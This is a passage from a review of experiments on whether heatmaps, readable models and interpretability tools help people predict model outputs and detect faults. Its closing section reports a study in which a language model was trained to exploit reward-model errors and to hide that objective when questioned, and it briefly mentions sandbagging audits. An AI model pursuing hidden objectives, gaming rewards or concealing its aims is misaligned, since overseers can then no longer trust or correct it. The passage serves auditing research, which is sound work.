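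The overall loss was statistically significant, as were the losses for classes that look alike and for errors based on the setting. The small gains for the first two causes were not significant.

It is less clear why the heatmaps made people's predictions worse. Shen and Huang drew the four other options at random from about 1,000 labels, so the classifier's answer was often the only option that resembled the photograph. People could choose it without understanding the classifier, especially when the two classes looked alike. The heatmaps may have distracted them from this easy way of guessing. If so, the experiment shows that heatmaps can make predictions worse, but not that they made people understand the classifier less well.

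### When knowing where to look is enough

Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped a lot in some cases and not in others. They used the same procedure throughout, which makes it easier to see what made the difference. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, with or without heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times. Each of the three experiments used a different pair of classes and about 30 people per condition.

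In the first experiment, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, because the researchers had trained it on biased photographs. In the second, a network distinguished two families of leaves that people could not tell apart by shape, and it seemed to rely on the veins or the edges. In the third, the aim was to understand why a standard network often confused two species of fox.

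The table shows each group's accuracy relative to people who saw no heatmaps, averaged over the three tests. A score of 1.00 means no benefit, and bold marks statistically significant gains.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion, which covers patches of the image and records the effect | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Saliency, which measures the effect of tiny changes to each pixel | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
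| SmoothGrad, which averages saliency over noisy copies of the image | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |

In the last husky and wolf test, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84.1% of the network's outputs, compared with 62.9% for people without heatmaps. The network was wrong on half of the images, so if participants recognized the animals, their hit rate for predicting errors exceeded their false-alarm rate by about 68 points with heatmaps and 26 points without. This is strong evidence that a heatmap can help people foresee failures. Someone who knows that the network relies on snow can predict that it will call a husky in the snow a wolf.

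Colin and colleagues explain the different results by saying that a heatmap shows where the evidence lies in an image but not what property of that region matters. In the husky and wolf photographs, the highlighted background is visibly different for the two classes, so the location is enough to reveal the rule. On the leaves, people who look at the veins or edges can see a difference they had overlooked. But if a heatmap highlights a fox's ears, it doesn't show whether the network relied on their length, width or colour, and the ears of the two species look much the same.

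To test this idea, the researchers used a computer to measure how alike the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. The more alike the regions were, the less the heatmaps helped. The relationship was strong, but the researchers looked for it after seeing the results, and the data came from only three pairs of classes. The fox experiment also differed in other ways. For example, it used a different network, and nobody knew what rule that network followed.

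The form of the heatmap also had to match the rule. Grad-CAM highlights broad patches, which suited a rule based on the background. Saliency highlights many scattered pixels, and it was one of the two weakest methods for the background but among the best for the leaves, where the evidence was fine detail.

Shen and Huang's results seem to conflict with this account, because their heatmaps hurt participants' performance when the classifier had relied on the setting. One difference is that Colin and colleagues' participants saw the classifier apply the same rule in many examples and had only two classes to consider, while Shen and Huang's participants faced a new mistake in every photograph, with labels from about 1,000 classes. A highlighted background means little to someone who has not seen what the classifier does with other backgrounds. Shen and Huang's second experiment also included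 only 18 photographs in which the classifier had relied on the setting, so the estimate is rough.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 studies of image heatmaps and shows a similar pattern. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without explanations, 55.3% reported at least one benefit, 29.8% at least one harm and 70.2% at least one result with no effect. These figures overlap because a study could report several results. They also include tasks other than prediction, such as those in HIVE, where people judged outputs they could already see. Müller found that heatmaps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias or fault in a model. No study found that heatmaps consistently helped people predict a model's outputs, and the three that tested whether heatmaps helped people understand misclassifications found that they did not.

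In tasks about the model rather than the image, Müller also found that heatmaps tended to help people when the model was wrong, but had no effect or did harm when it was right. The same pattern would appear if heatmaps simply made people more suspicious of the model.

If location is not enough, an explanation could show people other images that the network treats as similar. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Won't You See My Neighbor?* with a classifier that decided whether photographs were about baseball. The 149 participants predicted its output for three blocks of 20 photographs and received feedback after each one. In the last two blocks, half of the conditions also showed the four images closest to each photograph in the network's representation. In the last block, people who saw these neighbours correctly predicted an average of 14.3 of the 20 outputs, compared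 with 12.8 for the control group.

The difference is reliable, but the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs, so someone who always expected it to be right would have done almost as well. The neighbours also made people worse at recognizing baseball themselves, and the accuracy of their own labels fell from 98.9% in the first block to about 93% once the neighbours appeared. People who saw the neighbours made only about 0.5 more correct predictions than the control group in the second block and 1.5 more in the third, while in each of these blocks they mislabelled about one more photograph than in the first.

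### Does a more faithful heatmap help more?

Poor results could mean that the heatmaps were inaccurate. Colin and colleagues checked this with a common measure of faithfulness: they removed the pixels each heatmap ranked as most important and recorded how far the model's score dropped. More faithful methods did not help people more. In the two experiments where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. But the methods also differed in how their heatmaps looked, so the effect of faithfulness is hard to isolate.

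Baer and colleagues isolated it by making their own heatmaps. Each of their artificial curves was a random line of 200 points with a peak or valley added to a 30-point stretch. An added peak made the curve Class A and an added valley made it Class B. The random line had its own peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the added one. The simulated AI always classified curves by the added peak or valley, so the researchers knew exactly what a faithful heatmap should highlight.

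The researchers assigned 200 people to four groups. One group's heatmaps highlighted the right stretch of the curve, with some noise added to make them look realistic. For the other three groups, the researchers moved the highlighted stretch sideways until it overlapped with 85%, 70% or 55% of the right one. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without it, each with a heatmap. The heatmaps could not reveal the answer, because they showed where to look but not whether there was a peak or a valley.

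| Overlap with the true cause | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Guessing would score .50. Accuracy was 14.6 points lower with heatmaps at 70% overlap than with fully faithful ones, and 16.5 points lower at 55%. Both losses were statistically significant, so faithfulness affects how well people predict, at least when it differs this much.

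The effect of a smaller error is uncertain. Baer and colleagues decided in advance that a loss of 10 points, or two more mistakes in 20 predictions, would be large enough to matter. For each comparison, they tested whether there was any loss and whether they could rule out one that large. Between 100% and 85% overlap, the estimated loss was 6.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. That interval includes both no loss and losses larger than 10 points, so they could neither establish a loss nor rule out one large enough to matter.

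One reason is that scores varied more than expected. The researchers chose their group sizes assuming a standard deviation of .173, but it was .237 in the group with fully faithful heatmaps. That group split into people who predicted very well and people who stayed close to chance. Even with the expected variation, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a loss only if the loss was at least 8.6 points.

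Between 70% and 55% overlap, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a loss of 10 points or more. They interpret this as evidence of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap. If they are right, people can tolerate some error in a heatmap, but below the threshold the heatmap stops helping and further errors make little difference.

The scores also fit a steady decline in accuracy down to chance. At 70% overlap, accuracy was only 4.4 points above chance, so it could not fall another 10 points unless people did worse than guessing. Between 100% and 70% overlap, the estimated losses for the two 15-point steps were similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. Testing more levels in that range would help distinguish a threshold from a steady decline.

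The spread of scores gives some support to the threshold interpretation. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above .75. Less faithful heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. At 70% overlap, the highlighted stretch still covered 21 of the 30 points that mattered, yet as a group these participants never did clearly better than chance during training, while people with fully faithful heatmaps did so by the seventh prediction.

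Even with a perfectly placed heatmap, people had to work out which feature of the highlighted stretch mattered, as with the foxes. Only 14 of the 51 people in that group could say that the AI relied on peaks and valleys there. Of these, 12 predicted at least 80% of the test items correctly. Another 11 people reached that score while describing the wrong pattern or none, and the rest scored lower. Six people in the group described only the coloured areas, without mentioning the shape of the curve.

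People had little sense of how much less they had learned from the worse heatmaps. With full overlap, 59% agreed they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, where the average score was close to guessing, 37% still agreed. People using real systems also usually cannot check how faithful a heatmap is.

Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether heatmaps with 70% overlap were useless or misleading. It also couldn't test whether people can predict failures, because the simulated AI was always right. A faithful heatmap of a flawed model would highlight the wrong evidence, and people would have to recognize that the evidence was wrong to predict the failure. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the accuracy of the AI and of the heatmap separately to find out whether people recognize this.

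## Are simple, transparent models easier to predict?

People predict a transparent model's outputs more accurately when the model is small enough to work through and they can see it while predicting. In the largest set of experiments on the question, this didn't make them better at correcting the model's mistakes, and sometimes they did worse.

### The case for models that people can read

A heatmap only partly explains a computation that users can't see. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should avoid this problem by building models that people can read directly. A separate explanation can't match a complicated model everywhere, or it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about one case in ten, and a user can't tell which.

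An explanation that matches a model's outputs may still describe a different computation from the one the model performs. Rudin gives the example of a tool that uses age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both factors correlate with race in the data, so a rule about race could match many of the tool's outputs even though the tool never uses race.

Rudin's alternative for this task is a short list of rules, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

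- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. On the Florida data, its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in US courts that needs more than 130 pieces of information.

Anyone can predict the list's output in seconds and see which factors it leaves out. It doesn't include the dates of the offences, for example, so a reader might expect it to misjudge a 60-year-old whose four offences all date from his twenties. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thought many judges might not know this.

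CORELS keeps its lists short by minimizing

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin denied that such simplicity usually makes a model much less accurate. Many different models often perform almost equally well on a limited set of data, and the more there are, the more likely at least one is simple. Rudin suspected that this happens often, especially with tables of meaningful measurements. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) partly supports this. It describes one readable type, the additive model, as competitive on tables, particularly small ones, but less accurate when the outcome depends on complicated combinations of features. Deep neural networks generally do best where data is plentiful.

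Rudin's case rests on arguments and examples. Whether people actually predict readable models better is a question for experiments.

### How size affects prediction by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 online participants calculate models' outputs by hand. The analysis covered 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried their best. Each person worked through a decision tree, a very small neural network and a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability.

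Participants saw every number in the model, with blanks for writing in the intermediate steps of the two models that needed arithmetic. They then predicted the output for a slightly altered input, this time without the blanks.

| Correct answers | Original input | Altered input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
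| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

These scores are low for a task that required only following instructions. If everyone who got lost guessed, about 54% of people worked through the tree successfully, compared with 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the neural network. On the altered inputs, people did not clearly do better than guessing for the neural network. Some spent more than 30 minutes on it.

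For decision trees, people's accuracy fell as the number of operations grew. In one of the paper's examples, an input that passes through five levels of a tree requires 17 operations, and one that passes through ten requires 32. Slack and colleagues found no clear trend for the other two models, perhaps because those varied less in size. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations. No tree or logistic regression needed that many, so either the number of operations or the type of model could be responsible. All the models were perfectly accurate on their artificial data, so there were no model failures for people to predict.

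More complexity can slow people down without causing more mistakes. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested sets of up to ten rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens. Each extra rule added about one second to people's response time. Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that the rules used repeatedly, added about six seconds. Neither significantly reduced accuracy.

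Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the extra difficulty showed up as longer response times. They also kept only 367 of their 900 recruits, mostly by excluding people who failed practice questions. So capable people can cope with a somewhat larger model if they have time, but an overseer may have to decide quickly.

### Predicting a model of apartment prices

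In these two studies, people worked out a model's outputs from a complete description of it, but did not have to judge whether the model was right. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 online participants. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

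Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area and distance from the subway. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used all eight facts. For each version, some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its estimates. The researchers chose apartments that both versions priced the same after rounding, with one exception, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

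The two-feature version was simple:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet, this gives $840,000.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. After ten training apartments, participants with a model saw 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would estimate as the sale price, saw its estimate and then gave their own. The guess is forward simulation, and the final estimate shows whether people corrected the model when it was wrong.

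As expected, people who could see two weights predicted the model's estimates best (*p* < .001). People who could see eight weights did worst, even though they had enough information to calculate the answer. They did worse than people who saw no weights, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the large weight on bathrooms made the model's estimates much too high. Apartment 11, the exception mentioned above, had one bedroom and two bathrooms and sold for $649,000. The two-feature version estimated $1.19 million and the eight-feature version $1.10 million. The researchers invented apartment 12, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model estimated its price at about $1.5 million.

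For apartment 12, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated estimate than people who couldn't (*p* = .003). For apartment 11, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's estimate, but people who saw the weights ended up further from the true price (*p* < .001). People without a model estimated apartment 11's price more accurately than people with one.

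The model helped people with the ten ordinary apartments, though they would have done better still by copying its estimates. People who had a two-feature model with visible weights followed it no more closely than those who had an eight-feature model with hidden weights.

The other three experiments checked and tried to explain these results.

| Experiment | People | Main change | Did people who saw the weights correct large mistakes less? |
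|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Yes, most clearly for apartment 12 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, closer to the US norm | Yes, most clearly for apartment 12 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before hearing about the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

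### Why better predictions did not help people correct the model

Someone who knows the model's weights can work out that it will value apartment 12 at about $1.5 million. To notice that this is too high, they also need to know roughly what a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is worth, which the weights don't show.

People who could not see the model's weights wrongly assumed that it would take the strange layout into account, so they guessed too low when predicting its estimate. This made their predictions less accurate, but the prices they guessed were more sensible. Each person's guess was still on screen when they gave their own estimate, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that it acted as an anchor, pulling that estimate towards it. People who had predicted the model accurately would then have been anchored to an inflated price.

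In a pilot study for the third experiment, people gave a first estimate for each apartment before seeing the model's. Those who were shown the model's two weights gave first estimates closer to the model's than other people did. They seem to have learned the formula and used it themselves. If so, learning to predict a model can also weaken the independent judgement that people need to notice its mistakes.

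The researchers also suspected that people who were busy with the weights might not notice the odd layout because of information overload. In the third experiment, participants studied every apartment before they learned there was a model, and the number on screen was their own earlier estimate. The difference between the groups disappeared, which is consistent with both anchoring and overload.

The fourth experiment, a more direct test, used only the two-feature version. Participants no longer guessed the model's estimate, so they had no guess to anchor on. Two of the apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. For these, half the participants saw a message in red saying that the combination was unusual and asking them to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated estimates (*p* < .001 for both apartments). With the message,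 people corrected the model more whether or not they saw the weights, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

Anchoring on a guess about the model can't be the whole explanation, because the problem appeared even when nobody made such a guess. The evidence for overload is also incomplete, since two weights are not much information. Perhaps people noticed the layout but accepted the high price because the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, seemed to justify it. If so, the message would have helped by giving them a reason to doubt the formula. The experiment can't show whether people missed the problem or saw it and trusted the model anyway.

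Participants also made these corrections after seeing the model's estimate, so this tested error detection. They were not asked to predict which apartments the model would get badly wrong. The researchers made that prediction themselves when they designed the unusual apartments, because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. This is only one example, from experts who were looking for a flaw, but it shows that a readable model can help people foresee failures.

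The weights would not have revealed every failure, though. The model also undervalued one of the ordinary apartments, which had three bedrooms and two bathrooms, by $560,000.

### A linear model with too many weights

The apartment model with two features is simulatable, because a person can calculate its output from start to finish. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* distinguishes this from decomposability, which means people can examine each part of the model separately. A model with thousands of weights can be decomposable even if nobody could calculate its output by hand.

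One of the two models in the hotel-review study by Arora and colleagues was a simple, transparent linear model with a weight for each word. Participants predicted its output for each review, then edited the review to try to lower the model's confidence. They were not allowed to change what the review said about the stay. During training, some participants also saw highlights showing the weights of the words in the review.

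With an average of 7.5 edits per review, each participant saw the model's output for about 225 different texts, which gave them plenty of opportunity to learn. But those who saw the weights predicted only 54.5% of the linear model's outputs correctly, compared with 53.1% for those who did not, and guessing would score about 50%. The weights appeared only after each prediction, so participants had to rely on what they remembered from other reviews. The result therefore shows how little of the model they had learned. The experiment did not test how well they could have calculated its output with all the weights in front of them.

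The other model was BERT, a neural network whose workings nobody can read in this way. Some participants saw highlights from LIME or from integrated gradients, which scores each word by adding up its effect as the input changes gradually from a neutral starting point to the real review. The researchers also trained a linear model to copy BERT, and it matched BERT's output on 88.2% of a large set of other hotel reviews. Other participants saw the copy's weights as highlights, and one group of them also saw the 20 words that the copy associated most strongly with each label.

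| Model and explanation | Outputs predicted | Drop in confidence during training, in points | Drop in confidence during the test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, weights of the linear copy | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
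| BERT, weights of the copy and word lists | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved predictions, but some helped with editing. The linear model's weights helped a great deal while people could see them, but most of the benefit disappeared in the test without them. Arora and colleagues describe the remaining gain of about 3 points as significant at the 5% level. But their 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 6.0, so the weights may have had no lasting effect.

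In the test, edits by people given the word lists lowered BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than edits made without explanations (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 19.9). Unlike the highlights, the lists described the model's general behavior, so people could apply them to a new review.

Editing is a useful skill for an overseer in its own right. Someone who rewords a correctly identified fake review so that the model calls it genuine has found a failure. The researchers in the apartment study similarly used the weight on bathrooms to invent an apartment that the model would misprice. Both used a general fact about the model to construct a failure, which is easier than predicting which ordinary inputs it will get wrong.

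### Finding the weak regions of a readable model

Between a two-feature formula and a model with thousands of weights are additive models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) gives their general form:

*f(x)* = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + *f*₃(*x*₃, *x*₄) + …

Each term shows how one feature, or a pair of features, changes the prediction. A user can view a term such as *f*₁ as a curve, which might show predicted bike rentals rising with temperature and then levelling off.

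Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked 42 people to predict hourly bike rentals with the help of a simple, transparent model. The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130 and made some of its curves implausible. For example, it predicted more rentals in strong winds.

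Participants first studied 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly. They saw its predictions and curves, made their own estimates and then learned the true number of rentals. They also had help reading the curves, either from a chatbot or written questions and answers. Afterwards, they made estimates for new cases without feedback or help.

These estimates were off by 99.31 rentals on average, compared with 120.56 for the model (*p* < .001). Participants also did a task close to failure prediction, in which they answered questions about where the model was most wrong by choosing from six options, such as different ranges of wind speed. They did better than chance (17%) but were right only 33% of the time.

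The gains can't be attributed to the explanations, because everyone had both the curves and the feedback. Participants could also use common sense, since most people know that strong winds discourage cycling. Even someone with no idea where the model fails might beat it by averaging its prediction with their own reasonable guess. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people learned about the model, relied on what they already knew or picked up rules that worked for this task. They call the results preliminary and plan to add a group that uses a model with hidden workings. Average errors did not differ significantly between people who had the chatbot (100.73) and those who had the written answers (97.87).

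Some participants may also have struggled to read the model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested how well 25 people could interpret two types of additive model. One was a standard model of bike rentals that included terms for pairs of features, and the other was a redesigned type that shows how the curve for one feature changes under different conditions. The 13 people who considered themselves advanced or expert answered 30.8% of the questions correctly for the standard model and 65.4% for the redesigned type. The study did not balance the order of the models or the complexity of their data, so the redesign may not explain the whole difference. On the standard model, people who claimed more expertise did no better than the others.

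## Can explanations reveal a fault that nobody suspected?

Explanations have helped people confirm faults they already suspected, at least when the fault involved something they could see, but have been much less reliable at revealing faults nobody had thought of. Many failures come from spurious correlations, where a model relies on a cue that works in the training data but not elsewhere. Someone who knows the cue can predict where the model will fail, as people did in the husky and wolf test by Colin and colleagues, but anyone who doesn't know it has to find it first.

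### The husky in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin ran an earlier and more famous version of that test in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, choosing wolves that stood in snow and huskies that didn't. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever the bottom of the picture had snow or a light background, whatever the animal looked like.

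Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels. Eight labels were correct, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of each picture that contributed most to the label, and answered the questions again.

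| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped many students identify the cue, but the fault was easy to find. Snow is visible and easy to name, and anyone who sees it highlighted can tell that it doesn't make an animal a wolf. Both mistakes were also clues to it, and 12 students had already listed it among their guesses. No group answered the questions twice without explanations, so a second look at the photographs may account for some of the change.

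Another experiment in the paper used a fault that is harder to spot from a model's results. Two classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The first relied partly on message headers and authors' names. It labelled 94.0% of posts from the same collection correctly, but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many of these clues, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Online workers without expertise in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers and were good at picking the one that would work better in the real world, although it had scored lower on the posts.

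The workers had two advantages that an overseer often lacks. They could compare the faulty classifier with a partly repaired one, and they could read the irrelevant cues directly because the explanations were lists of words.

### Would people refuse to sell a faulty model?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would act on what a heatmap showed. Their 54 participants, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, played the role of quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated whether each model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

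One model was sound. The researchers created four faulty conditions:

- **Backgrounds:** they gave each breed its own background in the training photographs, so every Chihuahua appeared against blue sky and every Great Pyrenees against snow.
- **Random labels:** they trained a model on photographs with randomized breed names.
- **Reset layer:** they replaced the last layer of a trained model with random values.
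- **Unfamiliar breeds:** they showed a sound model breeds that it had never learned.

Participants rejected the last three mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely gave the heatmaps as their reason. The background fault was a better test of heatmaps because participants saw dogs on the same backgrounds as in training, so the model's labels would mostly have been right. The table shows the average ratings.

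| Type of heatmap | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (saliency) | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the first two types, people rated the faulty model much lower than the sound one, although some still recommended it. With integrated gradients, they rated it slightly higher. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's heatmaps highlighted something they did not expect, but many evidently did not consider this a strong enough reason to reject the model.

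Every participant saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how much the heatmaps contributed. Some participants may have become suspicious just from seeing the same background behind every dog of a breed.

Heatmaps also did little to expose wrong labels in the training data. In a separate computer test, Adebayo and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the training photographs. They then compared heatmaps of a mislabelled photograph with heatmaps of the same photograph from a model that had learned its correct label. The heatmaps were similar, scoring between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

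### When people don't know what to look for

Two years later, much of the same team varied whether people knew there might be a spurious cue (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*). They used three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They added a cue to the training images of only one class, such as the tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

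To check that a model had learned the cue, they added it to new images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if

P(output becomes the cue's class | cue added) > 0.85

and as sound if this probability was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

In the user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and left the other uninformed. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions:

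- **SmoothGrad** produced heatmaps.
- **TCAV** measured how strongly a chosen concept affected the output for a class. Someone first has to choose the concept, such as "hospital tag", and supply images that contain it.
- **Influence functions** ranked the training images by how much each had affected the model's result for a given image.

The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, uninformed | Faulty model, informed |
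|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed people with TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the explanations worked for people who didn't know about the cues. That may be slightly too strong, because uninformed people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while people without explanations gave both a 4. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but an overseer who vaguely distrusts a model without knowing why still can't predict which inputs it will get wrong.

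The three methods are hard to use for discovery because the user must first choose what to check. A heatmap exposes the hospital tag only if the user examines an X-ray that has one and asks about the class associated with the tag. Influence functions also need an image with the tag. TCAV tests only the concepts that someone has listed, and the scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist or finger joints, did not reveal that the model relied on the tag. A program that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

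The faulty model's heatmaps differed somewhat from the sound model's even on X-rays without the tag. For three of the four heatmap methods, the similarity between them was only 0.35 to 0.39. A researcher who has both models can see this difference, but a user with only one has no second set of heatmaps to compare.

Some cues are hard to detect even when people look for them. On the hand X-rays, heatmaps had similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81 with the true location of the tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 with that of the blurred background. TCAV also performed poorly on blur, even when the researchers tested for it by name. Real faults can be just as hard to see. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner that had taken the image.

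People can also mistake an explanation for evidence of a fault that isn't there. When the researchers gave images with the tag to a model that did not rely on it, the heatmaps still partly highlighted the tag. Someone who already suspected the tag could easily take this as proof. A safer test is to add the tag to an image and see whether the output changes, as the researchers did to classify their models. This test works without an explanation, but someone must already suspect the tag.

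*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concluded more hopefully that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It computed how well different kinds of explanation could expose such faults. But people may not notice information that a computer can extract, as with the heatmaps in the image-question study.

### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

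A fault in a language model may be a tendency that affects many different answers, and an explanation cannot show it by highlighting part of a picture. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted such a fault in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, and asked four teams to find it.

The fault concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the language model on made-up documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began exploiting the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. Further training taught it to conceal this objective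 when questioned.

The teams knew they were looking for concerning behaviour but not what kind. The model had a strange habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace this habit to the supposed errors and list more than 90% of them. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the errors.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours of work | Total researcher-hours |
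|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | Prompting, then sparse autoencoder | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Same, but no sparse autoencoders | Prompting and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompting only | Did not find it | 14+ | 70+ |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many "features". People work out what a feature represents by reading the training texts that activate it most. The only researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence describing an AI assistant with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked at which features became active. One of these features led the researcher to the made-up documents.

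This result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks, because the comparison is biased in favor of sparse autoencoders. Marks and colleagues had planned only one team with the tool. They split it in two after one researcher, working from New York, found the documents before most of the team in California had woken up. Team 1's time is therefore the time of the fastest person in a larger group. Team 3, which didn't have the tool, was faster than Team 2, which did.

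Team 3 used only prompting and the training data. It wrote the opening words of the model's replies to read like a private note about what not to mention. Some of the model's continuations mentioned reward models and a fictional Oxford study of their errors. The team was about to search the data for these terms when a search for a fictional person's name happened to turn up one of the documents.

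After the contest, the researchers searched the training data by meaning, using Team 1's sentence as the query. The 20th closest match was one of the made-up documents, although only one in 10,000 documents in the collection was made up. This search didn't use the audited model, so the sparse autoencoder may have helped Team 1 mainly by finding relevant text.

When the researchers started from an example of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with out-of-place chocolate, searching by meaning usually failed, but the sparse autoencoder still led them to the documents. They also listed the 83 features active more than 90% of the time at the marker that opens the model's reply, and two of these were about the supposed errors.

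An auditor could read through those 83 features without having a particular fault in mind, so this is the study's most promising example of interpretability revealing an unknown fault. But the researchers already knew the answer, and they came up with the method after noticing one of these features at that marker. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an audit of models that deliberately underperform on tests, warns that success under such conditions is not strong evidence that a tool would have worked in a blind audit.

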